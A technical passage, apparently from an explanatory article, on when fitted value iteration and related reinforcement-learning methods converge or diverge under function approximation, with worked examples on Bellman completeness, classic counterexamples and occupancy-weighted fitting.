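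The two-state problem shows both effects. Let the policy always go from A to B, so the true values are 18 and 20, and let F contain only the functions with V(A) = 9θ and V(B) = 10θ for some θ. The true values correspond to θ = 2. Starting from θ = 1.5, the values are 13.5 and 15, and their Bellman image is 13.5 and 15.5. No θ gives both of those numbers, and the best fit with equal weights on A and B is θ = 1.528, which gives 13.75 and 15.28.

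Repeating this brings θ to 2, but more slowly than the exact method, because each round multiplies the distance from 2 by 0.945 instead of 0.9. The factor is 0.908 if nine tenths of the data come from B, and 0.988 if nine tenths come from A. With other function classes and weightings, the factor can exceed one, and the iteration then diverges.

### What TD(0), Q-learning and deep Q-networks keep

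Most value-learning methods don't complete a regression before they change the targets. TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, evaluates a policy while the agent follows it. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it updates

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

where α is a small step size. Q-learning does the same for Q, with r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) as the target. Each update is one gradient step on the squared error for one transition, with the target treated as a constant. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) call such methods semi-gradient, because the step accounts for the effect of the weights on the estimate but ignores their effect on the target.

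A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns Q-values from experience. DeepMind used this method in 2015 to learn 49 Atari games from screen images. DQN modifies Q-learning by training on random batches from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, and by computing the targets with a target network, an older copy of the network that is updated only occasionally.

| Method | Whose values form the target | How long the target stays frozen | How far each fit goes |
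|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration | The previous fit, at its best next action | Until the fit is complete | To the minimum over F on all the data |
| TD(0) | The current estimate, at the next state under the policy | One update | One gradient step on one transition |
| Q-learning | The current estimate, at its best next action | One update | One gradient step on one transition |
| DQN | An older copy of the network, at its best next action | A set number of updates, such as 1,000 | That many gradient steps, each on a small batch |

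All four methods build their targets from their own estimates, as value iteration does. They differ mainly in how closely each round approaches ΠTf. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Q-learning and fitted Q-iteration as a single algorithm that takes one gradient step per round for Q-learning and infinitely many for fitted Q-iteration. *TD Convergence* (2023) does the same for evaluating a policy.

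DQN resembles fitted Q-iteration. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) writes it as fitted iteration over successive target networks, with the loss for each target minimized only approximately. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that a replay buffer keeps the data distribution nearly constant between target updates, similar to the fixed dataset in fitted Q-iteration.

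The number of steps can affect whether a method converges as well as how fast. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study policy evaluation with linear classes at the population level. They show that TD, fitted Q-iteration and the versions in between are all iterative methods for solving the same linear equations, but each multiplies the remaining error by a different matrix, so one can converge where another fails.

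The case of a single feature shows why. Suppose a complete fit multiplies the error in the weight by q, and each gradient step covers a fraction h of the distance to the complete fit. Then n steps per target multiply the error by

q + (1 − q)(1 − h)ⁿ

The factor q can be negative if a state and its successors tend to have features of opposite sign. For q = −1.8 and h = 0.1, the formula gives 0.72 for one step, −0.82 for ten steps and −1.8 for a complete fit. Training therefore converges with one or ten steps per target but diverges with complete fits.

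### Realizability and Bellman completeness

Theorists use two conditions to describe whether the function class F suits the problem. Realizability means that F contains the true value function, which is Q^π for a fixed policy and Q⋆ for the optimal policy. Bellman completeness, also called closure, means that applying the Bellman operator to any function in F gives a function that is also in F.

The one-parameter class F above is realizable, since θ = 2 gives the true values, but it is not complete. The Bellman image of the function with parameter θ is 9θ at A and 9θ + 2 at B, which belongs to F only when θ = 2.

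Jiang and Xie explain why the condition has to hold for every f in F. For fitted iteration to follow value iteration, F must contain the Bellman image of every iterate, but the iterates depend on the random data and can't be known in advance. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) traces the assumption to Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári's 2008 analysis of fitted value iteration, though Chen and Jiang cite a 2005 conference paper by the same pair.

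Under completeness, the fitting step returns Tf_k exactly, provided ν gives positive weight to every state-action pair. To prove this, suppose f_k is in F. Then Tf_k is also in F and fits itself with zero error. Any best fit g must also satisfy ‖g − Tf_k‖_ν = 0, and since every pair has positive weight, g equals Tf_k everywhere. Therefore f_{k+1} = ΠTf_k = Tf_k, which is in F. Repeating the argument from f₀ in F gives f_k = Tᵏf₀, so the iteration keeps the sup-norm guarantee of exact value iteration for any choice of positive weights, although each regression minimises a weighted L2 norm.

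The data must cover enough state-action pairs to determine the fit. Suppose the data for the two-state problem never include the action go in state A. A table is a complete class, but the regression leaves Q(A, go) undetermined. If the fitting program returns 100 for this entry at every iteration, the estimate of Q(A, stay) tends to 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91, although no policy is worth more than 18 from A. A class with fewer parameters needs less coverage. For a linear class, coverage is sufficient if the feature vectors in the data span the feature space, because the fit then determines every weight.

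Completeness usually implies realizability. Starting from any f in F, the functions Tf, T²f, ... all stay in F and approach Q⋆. If F is finite, the sequence must eventually repeat a function, and it can do so only at Q⋆, because until then every update brings it strictly closer. Jamieson notes in *Linear Function Approximation* that in a problem that ends after H steps, H updates from zero reach Q⋆ exactly. If F is infinite, it must also contain its limits for the implication to hold. For example, the set of all functions strictly below Q⋆ everywhere is complete, because updating such a function gives another one, but it doesn't contain Q⋆.

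Whether a class F is complete also depends on the Bellman operator. For a fixed policy, a linear class F is complete if it contains the expected reward and each feature's expected value at the next step, because the operator then maps any weighted sum of features to another weighted sum. These conditions are not enough when the operator takes a maximum over actions. The maximum of weighted sums is generally not a weighted sum, so one has to consider every choice of weights.

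### Where completeness holds

If F is a table, it contains every function of state-action pairs, and therefore every Bellman image. A table is also a linear class, with one feature per pair that is 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere. On a finite dataset, fitted Q-iteration with a table is exact value iteration in the model estimated from the data, which uses observed transition frequencies in place of the true probabilities.

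**Linear Markov decision processes.** In a linear Markov decision process, a known vector of d features φ(s, a) determines both the rewards and the transitions. The expected reward is φ(s, a)·θ_R for some vector θ_R, and the transition probabilities are φ(s, a)·ψ(s′) for some vector-valued function ψ. For any function f, the Bellman image is

(Tf)(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ_R + γ Σ_{s′} φ(s, a)·ψ(s′) max_{a′} f(s′, a′)

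The features don't depend on s′, so they come out of the sum:

(Tf)(s, a) = φ(s, a)·[ θ_R + γ Σ_{s′} ψ(s′) max_{a′} f(s′, a′) ]

The bracket is a fixed vector of d numbers, so Tf is linear in the features. The maximum doesn't break this linearity because it is taken only at next states, which are summed over.

Such a problem can be pictured as having d fixed probability distributions over next states, with φ(s, a) giving the proportions in which each action in each state mixes them. The value of any action then depends on only d unknown quantities, however many states there are. Jiang and Xie add that if the features are unknown but belong to a given set of candidates, the union of the linear classes for all candidates is still complete. Proofs for finite data also bound the size of the weights, which takes extra assumptions because an update can make the weights larger.

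Another way to shrink a problem is to group states and give all states in a group the same value for each action. Chen and Jiang prove that the class of such value functions is complete exactly when the grouping is a bisimulation, meaning that for every action, states in the same group have the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group.

If the grouping is a bisimulation, a function that is constant on groups has a constant maximum on each group, so its expected next value depends only on the probabilities of reaching the groups. These probabilities and the expected rewards agree within a group, so the Bellman image is constant on groups. For the converse, the Bellman image of f = 0 is the expected reward, which by completeness must be equal within groups. If f is instead c > 0 on one group and 0 elsewhere, its image is the expected reward plus γc times the probability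 of reaching that group, so these probabilities must also be equal within groups.

Suppose the state in the car-rental problem also recorded the weather, which had no effect on requests or returns. Grouping the states by their numbers of cars would be a bisimulation. Grouping states only because their optimal values are equal gives realizability, but not always completeness.

**Quadratic functions in control.** Completeness doesn't require a linear Markov decision process. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, point out that it also covers the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model in control theory. In a one-dimensional version, the state s is a position, action a moves it to s + a, and the reward is −(s² + a²). Suppose the current estimate gives position s a value of −ps² under the best action.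 Its Bellman image is

−s² − a² − γp(s + a)²

which is again a quadratic function of s and a. Maximising over a gives a value of −p′s², where p′ = 1 + γp/(1 + γp). So value iteration over infinitely many states reduces to updating a single number. At γ = 0.9, starting from zero, p takes the values 1, 1.47 and 1.57 and tends to 1.588. The rewards have no lower bound here, so the sup-norm proof doesn't apply directly, but p converges all the same. Unlike in a linear Markov decision process, completeness here relies on f being quadratic. If the next value were −s⁴, the image would not be quadratic.

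Enlarging a function class F can also make it approximately complete when the true problem is one of a finite set of candidate models. Jiang and Xie describe a construction that adds to F the Bellman image of every function in F under every candidate model, and repeats this for about as many rounds as the effective horizon. The construction works without restricting how the models behave. In contrast, adding arbitrary functions to a complete class can destroy completeness.

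Chen and Jiang's bound on the data that fitted Q-iteration needs grows with the logarithm of the number of functions in F, so enlarging F raises the bound much less than it raises the number of functions. With 1,000 candidate models and ten rounds, the number of functions grows by a factor of about 10³⁰, but its natural logarithm grows by only about 69.

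## How can the fitted version diverge when the class contains the right answer?

Completeness is a demanding condition, but realizability alone does not guarantee convergence. Even when F contains the true value function, repeated fitting may not find it, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed using an example with two states, one adjustable parameter and no decisions.

### The two-state counterexample

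State x₁ always leads to x₂, and x₂ always leads to itself. Every reward is zero, so both states have a true value of 0. The class F consists of the functions that give x₁ the value w and x₂ the value 2w, for any number w. Setting w = 0 gives the true values exactly.

Suppose the current estimate is (w, 2w). Both states lead to x₂, whose estimated value is 2w, so the Bellman image is (2γw, 2γw). It gives the two states equal values, which no member of F does unless w = 0. With equal weights on the states, the fitting step chooses the new parameter w′ that minimises

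(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 2γw + 4γw, and so

w′ = (6/5) γw

Each round multiplies w by 1.2γ. If γ is above 5/6, this factor exceeds one, and w grows without limit from any starting point except zero. At γ = 0.95 the factor is 1.14:

| Rounds | Fitted V(x₁) | Fitted V(x₂) | Exact V(x₁) | Exact V(x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 2.28 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
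| 5 | 1.93 | 3.85 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 3.71 | 7.41 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 13.74 | 27.49 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

At γ = 0.8 the factor is 0.96, and the iteration converges slowly. After 20 rounds w is still 44% of its starting value, while the exact method would have cut the largest error to about 1% of its starting value. At γ = 5/6, w never changes, so every function in F is a fixed point of the fitted iteration, no matter how far it is from the true value function.

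The growth comes from a compromise between the two states. At γ = 0.95, w would have to rise to 1.9w to match the Bellman image at x₁ and fall to 0.95w to match it at x₂. Least squares averages these values with weights of 1 and 4, the squares of the two features, which gives 1.14w. The Bellman update reduces the largest error from 2w to 1.9w, as the contraction proof guarantees, and the fit then raises it to 2.28w.

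The usual explanations for divergence don't apply here. The transitions are deterministic, so one recorded transition from each state is as good as infinite data. The fit has an exact formula, and the data cover both states equally. The example has no maximum over actions, although Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that similar examples exist with several actions. Jiang and Xie state as a proposition that fitted Q-evaluation can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimisation and a one-dimensional linear class that contains the true values.

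Realizability would be enough in ordinary regression, where a single fit to the true values (0, 0) would return w = 0. But the program computes its targets from its current estimate, and in this example F contains those targets only if the estimate is already correct.

Starting at w = 0 avoids divergence in this example only because the rewards are zero. Let γ = 0.95, and suppose x₁ gives a reward of −9 and x₂ gives a reward of 1 at every step. The true values are then 10 and 20, which F contains at w = 10. The fitted update becomes w′ = 1.14w − 1.4, so the distance from 10 grows by 14% each round. Starting from zero, the program reaches w = −127 after 20 rounds and estimates the value of x₂ as −255. If it starts at 10.01, w is off by about 4,900 after 100 rounds.

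The earlier problem with states A and B has the same transitions under the policy that always goes, and there the iteration converged. The difference is in the features. If the features are 1 for the first state and k for the second, each round multiplies the error by

γ (k + k²)/(1 + k²)

The earlier class had features of 9 and 10, so k = 10/9, and the factor was 0.945 at γ = 0.9. Whenever k is above 1 the factor is larger than γ, and the iteration diverges if γ is close enough to 1. For features of 9 and 10 that means above about 0.953. The worst ratio is k = 1 + √2, or about 2.41, where the factor is 1.207γ, so Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's choice of 2 is nearly as bad as possible. (All of this assumes equal weights on the two states, and other weightings give other factors.)

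Stopping each fit early doesn't prevent divergence either, and small steps only slow it down. When a complete fit has a factor of 1.14, the earlier formula for n gradient steps per target gives a factor above one for every n, as long as no step overshoots the fit.

In the 1994 version of their paper, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy wrote that the same example applies to Q-learning and TD(0). The 1996 published version limits this to "some (but not all) variants" of these methods. Whether the example applies depends on how often a method updates each state. An agent that learns while moving through this problem visits x₁ once and x₂ at every later step, and every update at x₂ moves w towards zero.

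### A version that ends

Sutton and Barto present the example with a terminal state. From x₂ the process now ends with probability ε at each step and otherwise stays in x₂. The Bellman image of (w, 2w) is (2γw, 2(1 − ε)γw), and the same least-squares calculation gives

w′ = γ (6 − 4ε)/5 · w

The iteration diverges when γ > 5/(6 − 4ε). With ε = 0.1 the threshold is 0.893, compared with 0.833 when the process never ends. When ε is at least 1/4, the factor is at most γ, so no discount factor below one causes divergence.

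The variant is also a counterexample without discounting. At γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the process ends with probability one, so exact value iteration converges by the argument for problems that end, but the fitted version multiplies w by 1.12 every round.

### Adding functions can break completeness

The same two states show how completeness differs from realizability as a class grows. Each class in this table contains the class above it, and every class contains the true values. The last column assumes γ = 0.95 and equal weights.

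| Class F | Complete? | What fitted iteration does |
|---|---|---|
| Only (0, 0) | Yes | Is correct from the start |
| (0, 0) and (1, 2) | No | Stays at (1, 2) forever if it starts there |
| All multiples of (1, 2) | No | Diverges unless it starts at zero |
| All multiples of (1, 2) and all multiples of (1, 1) | Yes | Converges |
| All functions of the two states | Yes | Is exact value iteration |

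In the second row, the Bellman image of (1, 2) is (1.9, 1.9). Its squared distance is 0.82 from (1, 2) and 7.22 from (0, 0), so the best fit is (1, 2) again. The iteration has converged to the wrong one of the two functions in the class.

The class in the fourth row fixes the problem in the third by adding the missing functions. The Bellman update maps any multiple of (1, 2) or (1, 1) to a multiple of (1, 1), so the first fit is exact, and from then on the error shrinks by the factor γ at each iteration. The multiples of (1, 1) alone would also be a complete class containing the true values, with only one parameter, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a class is safe.

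Chen and Jiang observe that adding functions to F never hurts realizability but can break completeness. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a single function can be enough, as in the second row. Jiang and Xie note that this makes it much harder to choose between classes. In supervised learning, when a model underfits, switching to a richer class will not make the best approximation in the class worse. In fitted iteration, the richer class may violate completeness by more than the smaller one did.

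Requiring F to contain the value function of every policy, instead of just one, does not help much either. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives an example with deterministic transitions where a linear class satisfies this stronger condition and is still not complete. The two-state example is another, since it has only one policy.

Sometimes a larger function class stops the divergence without making the answer right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) considers TD updates applied only at the first of two states. If the states' estimated values are w and 2w, the updates diverge when γ is above one half. If an extra parameter u changes the estimates to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the updates converge.

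But at γ = 0.95, starting from w = 1 and u = 0, small enough steps take the estimates at the two states to 361 and 380. The updates stop there because the first estimate equals 0.95 times the second, even though both true values are zero.

### The claim that realizability is enough

The mistaken version of the result still appears in print. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an error bound for fitted value iteration and attributes it to Munos and Szepesvári. After K rounds, the bound is a constant C times the sum of the initial error multiplied by γ^K, an approximation error, and a term for finite data. Rawat writes that if F contains V⋆, the approximation error is zero and the bound "recovers exact convergence".

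The two-state example contradicts this bound. F contains the true values and the data are effectively infinite, so the bound reduces to C γ^K times the initial error. The actual error is (1.2γ)^K times the initial error. For the bound to hold, C would have to be at least 1.2^K, which is about 38 after 20 rounds and 83 million after 100. But C depends only on how well the data cover the states, so it cannot grow with K. The bound as printed therefore fails even at γ = 0.8, where the iteration converges.

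The problem lies in how the survey defines the approximation error. It takes the smallest value of ‖Tf − f‖ over all f in F, which is zero as soon as one function in F is a fixed point of T. The true value function always is. The quantity that matters for fitted iteration is the inherent Bellman error, the distance from F to the Bellman image that fits worst:

sup over f in F of ( inf over g in F of ‖g − Tf‖ )

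Chen and Jiang use the first quantity to measure violations of realizability and the second to measure violations of completeness. For the multiples of (1, 2), the first is zero. The second is unbounded because the distance from the image of (w, 2w) to its best fit is 0.63γ|w| and w can be any number.

Rawat supports the claim with the Brock–Mirman economy, a standard growth model in which a household divides its output between consumption and next period's capital. Fitted value iteration does converge there, but the reason is that its Bellman images stay in the class, which is a form of completeness. The household's reward is the logarithm of its consumption. Suppose the estimated value of having capital k′ next period is b log k′ plus a constant, with b > 0. The best share of output to save is then the same at every level of output y, and the Bellman image is (1 + γb) log y, plus terms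 that don't depend on capital. Output is proportional to a power of current capital, so the image is again linear in log capital.

For fitted iteration, data coverage cannot replace completeness. A later section of the same survey correctly states that realizability is not enough, but adds that the class must be complete "or else the data must cover the states a good policy visits." An agent that starts in x₁ spends a discounted share 1 − γ of its time there and a share γ in x₂. Each state makes up half the data, so no state is visited more than twice as often as it appears in the data. The iteration diverges despite this excellent coverage.

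Fitted value iteration can succeed on an individual problem without completeness. The two-state iteration converges to the right answer for every γ below 5/6, although the class is just as incomplete there. Mhammedi and colleagues call completeness a necessary condition for least-squares value iteration to succeed, citing Tsitsiklis and Van Roy for the divergence that can occur without it. A general guarantee does require something beyond realizability, but the claim is too strong for individual problems.

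### Baird's example has a different cause

Leemon Baird published another famous example of divergence in 1995. Sutton and Barto use a version with seven states, no rewards and γ = 0.99. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state. The data come from a different policy, which visits all seven states equally often, so this is off-policy learning.

The class is linear with eight weights. State i has the estimate 2wᵢ + w₈ for i = 1 to 6, and state 7 has the estimate w₇ + 2w₈, so all seven estimates share w₈.

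This class can represent any function of the seven states, because one can set w₈ to zero and choose the other seven weights to give each state any value. Equivalently, the feature vectors are linearly independent. The class is therefore complete, and Sutton and Barto note that if each fit is carried to completion, the method reduces to ordinary dynamic programming with a table, which converges.

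The divergence appears when each round takes only one gradient step towards the targets before recomputing them. Sutton and Barto start with all the weights at 1 except w₇, which is 10, so the first six estimates are 3 and the seventh is 12. Every state leads to the seventh, so every target is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. A complete fit would set all seven estimates to 11.88, the next would set them to 11.76, and they would keep shrinking towards zero.

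Taking a single gradient step per sweep instead makes the estimates diverge. The first six estimates are far below their target, so the step raises them, partly by raising the shared weight w₈. The seventh estimate includes 2w₈, so with Sutton and Barto's step size of 0.01 it rises from 12 to 12.15, even though its own target is below 12. This raises the next target for every state. After 1,000 sweeps the seventh estimate is about 680, and in the long run it grows by about 0.24% per sweep. The calculation involves no randomness, and Sutton and Barto report that it is unstable for any positive step size.

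Baird's example therefore doesn't show that fitted iteration can diverge with a complete class. The targets move after every step, before the estimates have caught up with them. A program that held its targets fixed for long enough would converge, whereas in the two-state example with γ above 5/6 no amount of fitting helps. (Sutton and Barto add that Baird's example also converges if the updates follow the distribution of states that the evaluated policy itself visits.)

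### Converging to a poor answer

An iteration can also converge to a badly wrong answer. *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning* (Bertsekas, 1995) describes an undiscounted chain of states numbered from n down to 0, where each state i leads to state i − 1 and the process ends at state 0. The class is linear with one weight w and estimates the value of state i as i·w. In general it doesn't contain the true values, so this example lacks even realizability.

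In one of his two cases, n is 50. With costs converted to rewards, every move gives −1 except the move out of state 50, which gives +49. The true value of state i is then −i for every state up to 49, and 0 for state 50. A straight line fits these values quite well except at state 50, and the least-squares fit has w = −0.94.

TD(0) converges to w = +0.96, so the estimates have the wrong sign. State 49, for example, has a true value of −49 but an estimated value of +47. This happens because TD(0) only compares neighbouring estimates. In this class, each move lowers the estimate by w, so the estimates are consistent only if w equals the reward of every move. Since the rewards differ, TD(0) settles on their average, weighted by the state number i. The reward of 49 has the largest weight and outweighs all the others.

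Complete fits lead to the same wrong slope, w = 0.96. With equal weights on the 50 states, each round of fitted value iteration multiplies the distance from this slope by 0.97, so the iteration converges to it steadily. The result has a root mean squared error of 56, compared with 6.9 for the best function in the class and 28 for an estimate of zero in every state, which the class also contains.

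## Why does the fitting step undo convergence, and what restores it?

Fitted iteration alternates between a Bellman update and a fitting step, and each limits errors in a different norm. For a fixed policy, the Bellman operator shrinks the sup norm of an error by at least the factor γ. Least-squares fitting never increases the weighted L2 norm of an error. But the Bellman operator can increase the weighted L2 norm, and fitting can increase the sup norm, so the two together need not shrink either. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) traces the instability of fitted policy evaluation to this mismatch. *Continuous State Dynamic Programming via Nonexpansive Approximation* (Stachurski, 2006) makes the same point about economic models, showing that a scheme that represents every Bellman image well can still produce a sequence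 of fits that does not approach the true values.

### What each step does to an error

Fitting cannot increase the L2 norm because, for a linear class, it is an orthogonal projection. Split any function h into its best fit Πh and the remainder h − Πh. The two parts are orthogonal under ν, since otherwise a small change to Πh would reduce the error. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖h‖²_ν = ‖Πh‖²_ν + ‖h − Πh‖²_ν

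so Πh is never larger than h. Since Πf − Πg = Π(f − g), fitting never moves two functions further apart in this norm. The last statement also holds for any closed convex class, meaning one that contains its own limits and every weighted average of its members.

Both norms grow in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, where every transition leads to x₂ and the class gives the states the values w and 2w. The true values are zero, so the estimates are also the errors. One round at γ = 0.95, starting from w = 1 and with equal weights on the states, goes as follows:

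| | Estimates | Sup norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| After the Bellman update | 1.9, 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.90 |
| After the fit | 1.14, 2.28 | 2.28 | 1.80 |

The Bellman update lowers the sup norm but raises the L2 norm, and the fit does the opposite. Both norms are 14% higher at the end of the round than at the start.

The fit can raise the sup norm because its weights on the targets can add up to more than 1. If the targets at the two states are y₁ and y₂, least squares sets w = (y₁ + 2y₂)/5, so the fitted value of x₂ is 0.4y₁ + 0.8y₂. These weights add up to 1.2, so when the two targets are equal, the fitted value of x₂ is 20% larger than either target.

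The Bellman update raises the L2 norm because it copies the larger error, at x₂, into x₁. Write (Ph)(s) for the expected value of h at the next state under the policy, so that Tf − Tg = γP(f − g). The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and so

‖Ph‖²_ν ≤ Σ_{s′} (νP)(s′) h(s′)²

where νP is the distribution of the next state when the current state comes from ν. If the policy tends to move to states that are rare in the data, errors in those states count for more after the update than before it. In the example, half the data come from x₂ but every transition leads there, so the squared norm can double, and one update can multiply an error's L2 norm by as much as √2 γ.

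### An exact test for linear classes

The norms give only upper bounds. Growth in one round of fitting doesn't prove that the iteration diverges, and for linear classes an exact test exists. Suppose each function in F has the form φ(s, a)·θ, where φ(s, a) is a fixed vector of features and θ is a vector of weights. Define two matrices:

Σ = E_ν[ φ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ ]

C = E_ν[ φ(s, a) φ(s′, a′)ᵀ ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. Σ measures how the features vary together within a single state-action pair, and C measures how the features of one pair relate to those of the next.

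Each round minimises the mean squared difference between φ(s, a)·θ and the target r + γ φ(s′, a′)·θ_k. Setting the gradient to zero gives

Σ θ_{k+1} = b + γ C θ_k

with b = E_ν[φ(s, a) r]. If Σ is invertible, which means that the data determine every weight, then

θ_{k+1} = Σ⁻¹b + γ Σ⁻¹C θ_k

Each round therefore multiplies the difference from a fixed point of this recursion by the matrix M = γΣ⁻¹C. The powers of a matrix tend to zero exactly when its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below one. So fitted iteration converges to the same answer from every starting point if and only if the spectral radius of M is below one, a condition that Wu and colleagues also derive. In the two-state example, Σ = (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and C = (2 + 4)/2 = 3 are single numbers, so M = 1.2γ.

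The rewards don't appear in M. A program can estimate Σ and C from recorded transitions and check for divergence before fitting a value function.

Every complete linear class passes the test under any weighting, because each fit reproduces the Bellman image exactly. The expected next value of each feature is a linear combination of the current features, so C = ΣA for some matrix A. Then Σ⁻¹C = A, which does not depend on ν.

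Even when M passes the test, the weights can get worse before they converge. Suppose M has rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9), so its spectral radius is 0.9. After k rounds, an initial error of 1 in the second weight adds 10k × 0.9^(k−1) to the error in the first weight. This amount reaches about 39 around the tenth round before it shrinks toward zero, so a program that stops after ten rounds would return one of the worst answers of the run.

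The test also applies in one direction to programs that stop each regression early. Wu and colleagues prove that if complete fits converge, partial fits also converge, provided they take enough gradient steps per target and the steps are small enough for the regression itself to converge.

Starting from zero, the weights after k rounds are (I + M + … + M^(k−1)) Σ⁻¹b. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) uses this power series to explain the difference between the true weights and what fitted iteration computes. Under realizability, the true weights always solve θ = Σ⁻¹b + Mθ, but in general they equal the power series only if the test passes. With rewards of −9 at x₁ and 1 at x₂, the two-state equation at γ = 0.95 is w = 1.14w − 1.4. Its solution is the correct w = 10, but the series −1.4 (1 + 1.14 + 1.14² + …) diverges to minus infinity.

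### Weighting the data as the policy would

The matrices Σ and C depend on the data distribution ν, so changing the weights in the regression can change the verdict. Let d be the weight on x₁ and 1 − d the weight on x₂. Then Σ = d + 4(1 − d) = 4 − 3d and C = 2d + 4(1 − d) = 4 − 2d, and each round multiplies w by

γ (4 − 2d)/(4 − 3d)

| Weight d on x₁ | Factor at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 |
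| 0.25 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.976 |
| 0 | 0.95 |

At this discount factor, the iteration converges if x₁ has less than 2/11 of the weight, or about 18%.

Weighting the fit by a stationary distribution μ of the policy restores convergence for every problem and every linear class. If the current state-action pair is drawn from μ, so is the next one. Setting ν = μ in the inequality for ‖Ph‖² above therefore gives νP = ν, and the right-hand side becomes ‖h‖²_μ. So averaging over next states never increases the μ-weighted norm, and T contracts in that norm by the factor γ. Fitting with the same weights doesn't increase the norm either, so ΠT is also a γ-contraction, and its iterates converge geometrically to a unique fixed point. The proof needs neither completeness nor realizability.

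The fixed point f̂ is also close to the best available answer. Suppose F is linear and the best fit to the true Q^π has an error of e in the μ-weighted norm. The difference f̂ − Q^π splits into f̂ − ΠQ^π, which lies in the class, and ΠQ^π − Q^π, which is orthogonal to it. Because f̂ = ΠTf̂ and Q^π = TQ^π, the first part has norm at most γ‖f̂ − Q^π‖. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖f̂ − Q^π‖²_μ ≤ γ² ‖f̂ − Q^π‖²_μ + e²

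and so ‖f̂ − Q^π‖_μ ≤ e/√(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.95 the iteration's answer is at most 3.2 times as far from the truth as the best function in the class. For closed convex classes that are not linear, the triangle inequality gives the weaker bound e/(1 − γ), or 20 times.

If the policy settles into a single pattern of visits, an agent that follows it for a long time collects data in roughly the proportions μ. This is the on-policy case, and it explains why the examples of divergence for complete fits all involve data that the evaluated policy would not have produced. In the two-state problem, the policy ends up in x₂ and stays there, so μ has d = 0 and the factor is γ.

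In the same calculation, stationary weighting gives x₁ zero weight, so the regression ignores it. This is harmless with the one-parameter class, because the value of x₁ follows from that of x₂, but a tabular fit would never learn anything about x₁. A bound in the μ-weighted norm does not limit the error at states the policy leaves for good, which often include its starting states.

Exact stationarity isn't always necessary. *Stable Linear Approximations to Dynamic Programming for Stochastic Control Problems* (Van Roy and Tsitsiklis, 1996) proves convergence with equal weights whenever T contracts in the ordinary Euclidean norm on the functions in the class, even when the agent chooses actions. Its example is a grid of states, such as the lengths of several queues, each between 0 and k − 1. Each step changes at most one coordinate, by at most one, and the class consists of linear functions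 of the coordinates plus a constant. The condition holds if k > 6/(1 − γ²) + 3, so 65 points per side are enough at γ = 0.95 and 305 at γ = 0.99. On a grid this large, one step barely changes the value of a linear function compared with how much the function varies across the grid.

### Reweighting data from another policy

The program can reweight off-policy data to match on-policy data by multiplying each squared error by a density ratio, which is the frequency of the state-action pair under the evaluated policy divided by its frequency in the data. Temporal-difference methods used this idea first. Van der Laan and Kallus apply it to fitted Q-evaluation, where the rest of the regression, including the targets and the function class, can stay the same.

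Instead of the stationary distribution they use a discounted occupancy. Imagine a process that follows the evaluated policy, but at each step restarts with probability 1 − β from a state drawn from the data, with an action drawn from the policy. Let ξ be this restart distribution. The long-run frequencies of the process are

d_β = (1 − β)(ξ + β ξP + β² ξP² + …)

and they satisfy the balance equation d_β = (1 − β)ξ + β d_βP. The restarts keep some weight on every state in the data, and the policy doesn't need to have a stationary distribution.

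The contraction proof follows the stationary one, with a small loss. The balance equation says that β d_βP is one of two non-negative parts of d_β, so no pair is more than 1/β times as frequent after a step of the policy as before it. Hence

‖Ph‖²_{d_β} ≤ Σ (d_βP) h² ≤ (1/β) ‖h‖²_{d_β}

and T contracts by the factor γ/√β in this norm. The factor is below one if β > γ². The natural choice β = γ gives √γ, and the factor falls towards γ as β approaches 1.

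In the two-state problem with γ = β = 0.95 and a uniform restart, the process is in x₁ only when it has just restarted there, which happens in half of restarts, so the fraction of time it spends in x₁ is d = 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Each round then multiplies w by 0.95 × 3.95/3.925 = 0.956, a little better than the guaranteed 0.975. After 20 rounds, w is 41% of its starting value, whereas unweighted iteration makes it almost 14 times as large.

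The theorem requires the class to be closed and convex, which includes linear classes and many classes of smooth functions, but not neural networks of a fixed finite size. It also requires coverage, meaning that every state-action pair the evaluated policy would visit must have some probability in the data, since weighting cannot make up for missing transitions. The finite-sample results assume more, including independent transitions, bounded rewards and weights, and a separate sample for estimating the weights.

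The density ratio is rarely known, so van der Laan and Kallus estimate it with a separate iterative method that uses the balance equation and no rewards. Errors in the ratio matter only through their product with the distance between the Bellman image and its fit. If the value class is complete, that distance is zero and wrong weights do no harm. If the value class contains Q^π but isn't complete, the distance vanishes as the estimate approaches Q^π, so small errors in the weights have less effect than their size suggests. When the ratio class and the value class each contain the right function, the combined procedure converges to the true values as the data grow.

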